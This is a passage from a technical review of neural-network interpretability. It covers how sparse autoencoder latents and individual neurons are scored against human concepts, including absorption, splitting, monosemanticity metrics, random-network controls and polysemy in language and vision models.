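A strong enough penalty can also remove the specific latents altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, in which apple, banana and pear share one latent for fruit. Suppose *k* members of such a family are active at once, and each one's direction is a shared family direction plus an individual part of length α, perpendicular to everything else. With a penalty of λ per active latent, coding each member separately costs λ*k*. Coding only the family costs λ plus a squared error of *k*α². The shared latent is cheaper when

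λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1).

Zhang and colleagues derive this threshold. In their synthetic data, it was within 15 per cent of the point where the change happened in all 30 settings. After the change, only the general concept still has an accurate latent. For example, the best unit for "apple" is also the best unit for "banana", and it fires on every pear.

### Matching a concept to one latent or several

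If autoencoders split a concept across several latents, a small group of latents should match the human label better than the best single latent. Klotz and colleagues tested this on the 312 bird attributes in CUB and the object labels in COCO. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on image representations from two vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

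Their one-to-one matching picks the latent with the highest F1 for each concept. Their many-to-one procedure builds a group:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the images with the concept, using a variant of F1 that can give precision more weight than recall.
2. Set aside the images on which that latent fires.
3. Pick the latent that best matches the remaining images with the concept.
4. Count the concept as present if any chosen latent fires, and stop when another latent no longer improves F1.

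For the three names, the best single latent has an F1 of 0.67, while the procedure picks all three latents and reaches 1.

In Klotz and colleagues' experiments, groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents for all four kinds of autoencoder and on both datasets. Part of this result is automatic, because if both methods select by ordinary F1, the group starts with the same latent and grows only when its score rises. Larger dictionaries also produce more chance matches, so the researchers subtracted the score an untrained autoencoder achieved with the same procedure to compare autoencoders of different sizes. Groups still scored higher than single latents after this adjustment. When the researchers allowed up to 20 latents per concept, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten.

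Choosing latents by their individual scores worked much worse. For an autoencoder with 2,048 latents on COCO, the ten individually best latents together scored 0.16 above the untrained baseline, compared with 0.40 for the step-by-step procedure. But even the best groups scored well below a linear probe on the original representations.

The procedure can repair splitting, because a female name is present if the latent for Anna, Mary *or* Lily fires, but it cannot repair a division into parts that must occur together. For example, an autoencoder might divide "striped belly", the concept Klotz and colleagues use to motivate their method, into one latent for stripes and one for bellies. Both latents must fire for the concept to be present, but the procedure accepts either, so it would also accept a bird with a plain belly.

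A latent can also match a concept well by responding to something else in the picture. One latent that matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. After curation they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Their score rises when the matched latents switch on for an added attribute and off for a removed one.

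For TopK autoencoders, a common kind, the label match on CUB kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked early and then got much worse. The edits also affected latents matched to attributes that had not changed. These latents switched on or off in 12 per cent of cases on COCO and 21 per cent on CUB. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, though the CUB rate is about one in five.

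### One latent, five latents and all of them

Another way to test the latents is to compare the best one with a probe that can use them all. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* for a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. They trained autoencoders on the network's activations for each amino acid in a protein chain. Each autoencoder had 2,048 latents, of which 256 could be active at once. The concepts were helix, strand and coil, the three local shapes a chain can take.

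At the output of the network's main trunk, a linear probe on the original activations had an F1 of 0.85 for helix, while the best latent had 0.73. For strand, the figures were 0.82 and 0.51. Across the three shapes, the best latent's F1 was 0.12 to 0.32 below the probe's. But a probe on all the latents reached about 97 per cent of the original probe's F1 in the trunk, and about 82 per cent in the module that generates the coordinates.

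In the trunk, the autoencoder kept nearly all the information that a linear probe can use, but did not concentrate it in one latent. Splitting, absorption or a mixture of several concepts in each latent could produce this result, and the F1 scores don't distinguish between them. This autoencoder was also not very sparse, since an eighth of its latents could be active at once.

Incomplete labels can make a unit look worse than it is. When Jedryszek and colleagues scored the helix probe against a curated database that leaves most amino acids unlabelled, its F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41. About 90 per cent of the apparent false positives were actually helices, so the same missing labels would lower the score of even a perfect latent.

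*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared one latent with five on 113 yes-or-no language tasks. It used activations from two small language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small, and dictionaries of 12,288 latents with about 128 active at a time. Six of the seven methods were sparse autoencoders. The seventh, the paper's own ConSDL, has no encoder and finds the latents for each input by optimisation.

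| Language model | Average AUROC with one latent | With five latents |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.80 |

The four extra latents added 0.05 to 0.08. A gain this small could mean that one latent holds most of the information about the concept, or that the information is spread over far more than five latents. On six image datasets, the gain depended heavily on the method. For activations from CLIP, one autoencoder's area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.24 with one latent to 0.50 with five, while ConSDL's rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

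Choi and colleagues also found a clear case of splitting. With a dictionary of 3,072 latents, ConSDL learned one latent for golden retrievers. With 12,288, six latents had similar directions, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. They fired on partly overlapping sets of images, so the split was less tidy than the one in the table of names. Two ordinary kinds of autoencoder kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes, so a larger dictionary does not have to split every concept.

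The latent that scores highest in a search may also be missing from the next autoencoder. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 per cent of latents recur when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. With ConSDL, the directions of matched latents from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 across four image and language models, 17.6 per cent above the average for the autoencoders. Unless researchers compare runs in this way, an attribution to a latent has been shown only for the autoencoder in which they found it.

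### Does the latent respond to anything else?

Other scores start with a latent and measure how similar the inputs that activate it are. Splitting can raise these scores. Separate latents for Anna, Mary and Lily each respond to more uniform inputs than one latent for all female names, even though none of them detects female names in general well.

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score (MS) for images. A separate image network turns each picture into a vector, and *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of pictures *n* and *m*. If *a*ₙ is the latent's activation on picture *n*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is the weighted average

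MS = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ, summed over all pairs of different pictures.

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent that fires on one picture in a hundred could never score above about 0.0001. Since the reported scores reach 1.00, the researchers presumably calculated the weighted average.

In a test with 71 people and 1,000 questions, participants saw the top 16 pictures for each of two units and chose the more focused set. The majority chose the set from the unit with the higher MS 79 per cent of the time. This figure was 56 per cent when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8.

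The best original neuron in each of five CLIP layers scored 0.01. When the autoencoder had no more latents than the layer had neurons, the best latents scored between 0.57 and 0.86, so having more units to choose from does not fully explain the improvement. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00 in every layer. That score is less impressive than it looks, because a latent that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1.

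MS depends on the network that supplies the vectors. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between pictures was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for the vision-language model BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. CLIP's average is high because its vectors are crowded around a common direction. A latent that fired on random pictures would score about 0.52 with CLIP and about 0.07 with DINOv3. The paper's MS values were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

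Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, doesn't need a second network. For two pictures that both activate the latent in question, it divides the number of latents that fire on both by the number that fire on at least one, then averages this overlap over many such pairs. If one picture activates latents for "parrot", "green" and "branch" and the other activates "parrot", "green" and "sky", the overlap is 2/4.

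In 16 of 18 autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the new Tversky score had a rank correlation above 0.75 with MS. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The Tversky score also has a bias towards autoencoders with few active latents, because two pictures that activate the same latent always share at least that one. With 10 active latents per picture, the overlap is at least 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64, the minimum is 0.008. Filus and Pokuciński report higher scores for TopK autoencoders with 10 active latents, and this higher minimum probably accounts for part of the difference.

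Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use labels instead of similarities. They record a unit's activations separately for each of *k* concepts, such as the four topics in a news dataset, and measure how far the distributions differ:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ *k*),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the pooled activations minus the average entropy within each concept. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A layer's score is the average over its units. The researchers compared the language model Gemma 2 2B with two autoencoders of different widths:

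| Units | IMDB | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| About 16,000 latents | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| About 65,000 latents | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Both autoencoders beat the original neurons on every dataset. More sparsity usually helped, but on SST-2, a set of film reviews, separability fell by 18 per cent when the number of active latents dropped from 116 to 55.

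For equally common concepts, JSD is the mutual information between the activation and the concept. The score is the square root of the fraction of the concept's entropy that the activation explains, so a unit can score high while responding to several concepts. A unit with the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four news topics would score a perfect 1, while the formula would give 0.64 to a unit that fires on all sports stories and nothing else. Fereidouni and colleagues instead assign a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. This rule also gives a 1 to a latent that fires once in the dataset, and it favours latents over ordinary neurons because ordinary neurons are rarely silent.

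### The most active latents

Most of these scores average over all latents, so a latent that rarely fires counts as much as one that is always active. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang tested whether this hides polysemanticity among the latents that matter most. They ranked each autoencoder's latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation, and sampled from each quarter of the ranking.

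For each sampled latent, a language model wrote a description based on strongly activating examples. A second model received the description and three new examples, one each with low, medium and high activation, and had to rank them by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The ranking task matters for rare latents. If a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, a random sample of text may contain neither, in which case a description that mentions only Socrates would pass a simple test of whether the latent fires.

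Zhang and Wang tested more than 28,000 latents from over 600 autoencoders. The ordering was fully correct 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, but 65 per cent of the autoencoders showed it, and it persisted when they compared latents that fired equally often. Two of the seven kinds of autoencoder showed no significant difference. Dominant latents might just be harder to describe in words, so the researchers also trained 210 autoencoders on synthetic data with known concepts. The dominant latents in these autoencoders were also less likely to fire within a single concept.

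Dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, which are latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, a latent in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some near-duplicates fire in different places, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one autoencoder, a latent that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives such as "whose" had a similarity of 0.74. The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times.

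With absorption, a specific latent covers the cases that the general one misses. Sharding instead splits one direction into several latents by unrelated context, so one latent might respond to colour in one kind of sentence and another to colour in a different kind. Either way, the best latent for the concept misses some cases of it.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A latent can pass tests like these even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In a further control, they replaced each word's vector with new noise every time the word occurred.

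A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions identified the words that activated each latent. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Among the smaller models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. The random-network control randomises the network itself, whereas Klotz and colleagues gave an untrained autoencoder activations from a trained network. In their comparison, MS barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders whose components stayed close to their random starting values lost only 6 per cent in explained variance.

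Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the latents responded to. They measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different words. In the trained networks, this spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random networks, it generally stayed low, and the latents responded to one or a few words.

An autoencoder could find a latent for "Lily" even in a random network, because the network's activations still carry the identity of the word. That latent might respond to every instance of the name and to nothing else. A latent for female names in general would be better evidence of learning, because nothing in entirely random weights would lead the network to represent Lily and Mary similarly.

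## What single neurons in trained networks turn out to hold

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because so many neurons in trained networks seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2026, several teams disputed this and reported that most neurons in large language models do something a person can describe. Their findings are compatible with low single-unit scores, because most of these studies describe what a given neuron does, whereas the scores are computed by choosing a concept and searching for the neuron that holds it.

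Nearly all the language-model studies below examine neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of a transformer, the usual design for a language model. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. An MLP first calculates a long list of activations, one per neuron, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the shorter vector it adds to the stream.

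### Probing with one neuron or several

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained *k*-sparse probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 concepts, such as a text's language, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation.

Even a layer with 2,048 neurons contains about 300 trillion different sets of five, so the researchers could not try them all. They first kept the neurons with the largest difference in means. For small *k*, they then used an algorithm that finds the provably best set of the remaining neurons. For larger *k*, they repeatedly retrained the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. But the initial filter can discard a neuron that does not respond to the concept but would cancel interference in one that does.

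If a concept has its own neuron, F1 is high at *k* = 1 and barely improves with more neurons. If the concept is in superposition, F1 starts low and rises as neurons are added. Suppose that two neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security" and nine other phrases, and 0 on everything else. All phrases are equally common, and only "social security" activates both neurons. Only a tenth of the phrases that activate each neuron are "social security", so one neuron alone gives an F1 of 0.18. The sum of the two activations is 2 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase, so a threshold of 1.5 on the sum gives an F1 of 1.

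Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of arrangement in the early layers. Individual neurons there fired on many unrelated short phrases, and only a combination of several could represent a compound such as "social security". They estimated from the size of the weights and biases that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports single neurons in the middle layers that seemed to be dedicated to broader concepts, such as "this is Python code", but treats conclusive statements about monosemanticity as out of reach. To test for a concept like "French", the paper used the mean or maximum of each neuron's activations over a passage, so a neuron that fires only on French nouns would also score well. Precision and recall give some indication of such mismatches. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents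 something narrower than the concept, while low precision with high recall suggests something broader or a polysemantic neuron.

Larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons on average, but the effect of scale varied by concept. Some concepts gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, others split into finer concepts, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern. An attribution in one model is therefore weak evidence about a larger model in the same family.

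Early layers also contain some neurons with a clear role. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The paper's method found it using the model's weights and a short calibration text, without searching through a large set of activations.

### Neurons, MLP outputs and the residual stream

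Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a language model needs for one behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much higher it scored "have" than "has". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average activations.

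They judged each set of units, or circuit, by two numbers. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains when only the circuit is active, ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, ideally 0, and is unrelated to Eastwood and Williams's measure of the same name.

Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output, which earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used. Each MLP in this model has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, and each coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons. One active neuron therefore changes almost every coordinate, so a circuit has to keep almost all of them to preserve that neuron's effect.

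Autoencoder latents still gave slightly smaller circuits at first. The gap closed when the researchers estimated each unit's effect with RelP instead of Integrated Gradients. RelP uses a single gradient through a simplified version of the model. About 200 neurons then gave nearly ideal values for both measures. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

The sentences followed four simple templates, and the researchers compared neurons with only one family of autoencoders in Llama. They counted a neuron separately for each token position. Neurons in a small circuit may also have other functions. For example, a neuron needed for "have" could also respond to dogs. Because the circuit contains two hundred neurons rather than one, even a distinction as simple as singular versus plural would probably get a low gap score.

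Results for MLP neurons do not carry over to the residual stream. About 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B write to the same 4,096 coordinates, so the need for compression is much greater there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on these grounds that models at or near full capacity use something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a weight-decomposition method that found fewer active MLP components than there are neurons.

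In theory, individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, they have some in practice, and the provisional explanation is that Adam, a training algorithm, scales its steps separately for each coordinate. Härle and colleagues took their activations from the residual stream, so the low scores they found provide little evidence about how concepts are arranged in MLP neurons.

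### One main job for each sign

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are interpretable as they are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, audited the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles".

The reason lies in how these MLPs work. In the Qwen and Llama models, a neuron's activation is

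*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*,

where *g* and *u* are two different weighted sums of the input. SiLU(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative, so *g* acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of *u* determines the sign of the activation. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream. A strongly negative activation therefore adds −*w*, which can have a completely different meaning from *w*. GPT-2 and Pythia use a function called GELU, which never falls below about −0.17, so their neurons have almost no negative pole.

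Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, so if the poles were independent, both would have one main job in only about 81 per cent of neurons. Even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

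A neuron's modularity score can depend on whether its positive and negative activations are treated as one unit or two. For example, suppose a neuron is 1 for French texts, −1 for texts that mention a dog and 0 for all others, where each property occurs in a tenth of the texts and the two never occur together. The neuron carries all 0.47 bits about each concept, so its modularity on Ridgeway and Mozer's formula is 0. The same activation can be split into two units, one holding the positive part and the other the size of the negative part, without changing anything else in the network. The positive unit then carries 0.47 bits about French and only 0.02 about dogs, so its modularity is 0.999.

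Separating the signs doubles the number of candidates in a search, but with 10,000 inputs, Yan and colleagues' error margin for accuracy rises only from 0.025 for 10,000 units to 0.026 for 20,000. The separation works less well for weak activations. SiLU is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate combined with a negative *u* produces a small positive activation.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. The share of poles with one job depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The analysis tool had missed this because it only looked at preceding text.

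The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to neighbouring patterns during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy" and then "do it yourself". This may explain why the three patterns share a neuron, but a program that used the neuron to detect "iy" would still wrongly flag "do it yourself".

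### Better neurons or better tools?

Cammarata also re-examined InceptionV1, the image network from which the idea of polysemantic neurons largely came. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to be spread over several of its dog neurons, and they interpreted this as superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata attributes the famous response to both cats and cars to a V shape they share.

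When Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader concepts, such as many kinds of car. This suggests that a shortage of neurons need not lead to neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of concepts, although it did in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks.

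Earlier studies of language models found far fewer interpretable neurons. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the rise to 90 per cent does not measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

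The method used to inspect a unit can make a large difference to how interpretable it appears. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, used three methods to generate pictures that show what activates each of 100 latents in a network trained on the vision model DINOv3. Four people, who did not know which method had produced each set of pictures, rated how clearly the set conveyed a common meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. The three methods averaged 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92. The latents were the same for all three, so a low rating can reflect the method instead of the unit.

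Others are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put our understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01 per cent. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite view of neurons, that many of them respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns, so a single description is bound to be vague.

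### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. The researchers, who include Cammarata, all work at Goodfire, so the study is not an independent test of the essay.

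The researchers traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

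AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether another model could use it to predict which passages would activate the neuron. The model was 95 per cent accurate when the alternatives were random texts. This comparison is easy because random texts rarely contain the near misses, such as angry reviews for a toxicity neuron, that reveal whether a description is too broad. The accuracy is also weak evidence that the descriptions work for neurons that rarely fire, because false alarms could still far outnumber correct detections.

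In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Replacing the real strong activations with simulated ones undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

The descriptions work best for strong activations, which also affect the model's predictions most. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations for each token raised the language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. This is a practical reason to set a high threshold when scoring a neuron, because a threshold just above zero would count many weak activations that have little effect and could make a selective neuron look broad.

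### How many neurons each token needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of whether this sparsity holds more widely, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The tests measured how many neurons had to stay active per token in each model to keep loss from rising by more than the same 2.9 per cent.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
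|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number needed per token still rose, because the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell.

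Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, an always-active MLP, untouched in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons that their procedure keeps from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12 per cent for the same loss.

These numbers are far from Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, but the two studies tested different tasks. Two hundred neurons were enough to choose between "have" and "has" when every other neuron was held at its average activation, which already supplied whatever the sentences had in common. To preserve the loss, a model has to predict every kind of next word. Neither count shows how many functions each neuron serves. A model could use 286,000 neurons for one token, and each could contribute a single clear property.

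inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look cleaner. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts seemed unusually selective, but only when the group measured them on the tokens that the router had sent to them. When the group sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and warns that the result may not apply there, because the router in that model depends much less on what the token is. For any such model, a researcher who scores a neuron has to decide whether tokens that never reached it count as negative examples. A test of Cammarata's 90 per cent figure was still to come at the end of November 2026.

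### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The studies so far mostly describe neurons by the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead examines what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active in a text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with religion, but in both texts it pushes the model towards the word "John".

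It does so at its negative pole, by adding −*w*. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John at all.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their criterion differs from the usual one, so the low figure does not conflict with earlier reports that neurons fire on many unrelated inputs. A neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector, so it pushes the output in the same direction whenever its activation has the same sign. It can fire in ten unrelated contexts and still contribute only one concept in each.

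The two criteria also suit different uses. The John neuron would be a poor detector for religious text, because it also fires on mentions of a hacking tool, but it would be much more useful for explaining why the model wrote "John". Making the model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### Word forms mistaken for superposition

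In the John example, the shared element is a word rather than a meaning. Similarly, a neuron that fires for both a financial bank and a river bank may be detecting the word "bank", not compressing two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how often shared words explain apparent superposition.

They compared how similar the MLP activations were for four kinds of sentence pair, covering 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters:

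| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" for money in both sentences | "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

Their lexical contribution ratio is

(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning),

where each term is the average similarity for that kind of pair. A value above 0 means that sharing a word makes the activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The ratio was positive in every model. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the influence of the word form weakened with depth but never disappeared.

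Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57 per cent of the pairs that activated the same neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. When the researchers corrected the polysemanticity score for neurons that detect word forms, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 were no longer flagged. They consider this a conservative lower bound, since the correction covered only the 50 strongest detectors for each word. The correction still leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained, and the researchers do not deny that real superposition exists.

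Sparse autoencoders had the same problem. Of the latents that were active on ambiguous words, 18 to 36 per cent responded about equally to both meanings, and in GPT-2 a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result. One latent responded to both meanings of 232 different words and fired on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it can hardly identify any particular word, although the researchers present it as a detector of word form.

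They also looked for neurons whose average activations for the two meanings were more than two standard deviations apart. Fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-2's neurons met this standard for a typical word. Some of those may have met it by chance, because the researchers had as few as five sentences per meaning. If activations are normally distributed, about 1.3 per cent of unrelated neurons would pass with five sentences per meaning, compared with only 0.03 per cent with ten.

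A test on separate data gave a less extreme result. For 20 ambiguous words, classifiers trained on the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons identified the meaning 89.8 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on all neurons scored 88.3 per cent, and those trained on neurons that barely distinguish the meanings on their own scored 83.6 per cent. The meaning is therefore easier to read from selective neurons, but the less selective ones may well carry much of it together.

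Calling the "bank" neuron a word detector explains its behaviour but doesn't make it a better detector of finance. As a finance detector, it would score well on a dataset of business news and badly on one that also contained river banks. So when the concept is a meaning, examples that use the same word in another sense are especially useful as negative examples.

### Clean neurons, but none for the concept

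Even if every neuron detected exactly one thing, there would be many human concepts that no single neuron detected. Suppose half of a set of texts are harmful, and a network has 20 neurons that each detect a different kind of harm, such as threats or insults. Each kind makes up a twentieth of the harmful texts, with no overlap, and none of the neurons fires on a harmless text.

The best single neuron then has an accuracy of 52.5 per cent and an F1 of 0.10. The mutual information gap and the local score are both 0, because all 20 neurons are equally good. With random feature directions, the best of 512 neurons reached about 70 per cent accuracy. A network of perfectly specific neurons can therefore score lower than a network in heavy superposition.

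Precision and recall distinguish these two cases. Each harm neuron has 100 per cent precision and 5 per cent recall, and Gurnee and colleagues treat high precision with low recall as a sign that a neuron is narrower than the concept. A neuron that responds to a random mixture of features has many false positives as well as false negatives. Counting a text as harmful when any of the 20 neurons fires would identify every harmful text without false positives, so Klotz and colleagues' step-by-step matching should work as well for neurons like these as it does for split latents.

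In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried to detect harmful text with neurons in open models. An AI agent or a similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples, using descriptions of the neurons, passages that strongly activated them, and their effects on the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. The classifiers' advantage may come partly from the labels, since a search that used labels might have picked better neurons.

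## Whether the best predictor also affects the output

A unit that no later layer uses can still predict a concept perfectly, and the output can depend on a unit that predicts the concept no better than chance. Suppose toxicity (*T*) and the mention of a dog (*D*) are independent, each present in half of the texts. A layer has three units, and the network flags a text as toxic when unit 1's activation minus unit 2's is above 0.5.

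| Unit | Activation | Unit's own accuracy for toxicity | Weight in the output | Network's accuracy with the unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T* + *D* | 75% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | *D* | 50% | −1 | 75% |
| 3 | *T* | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A search for the best predictor would pick unit 3, which does not affect the output. Unit 2 carries no information about toxicity, but it cancels the dog signal in unit 1. Without unit 2, the network flags every harmless text that mentions a dog.

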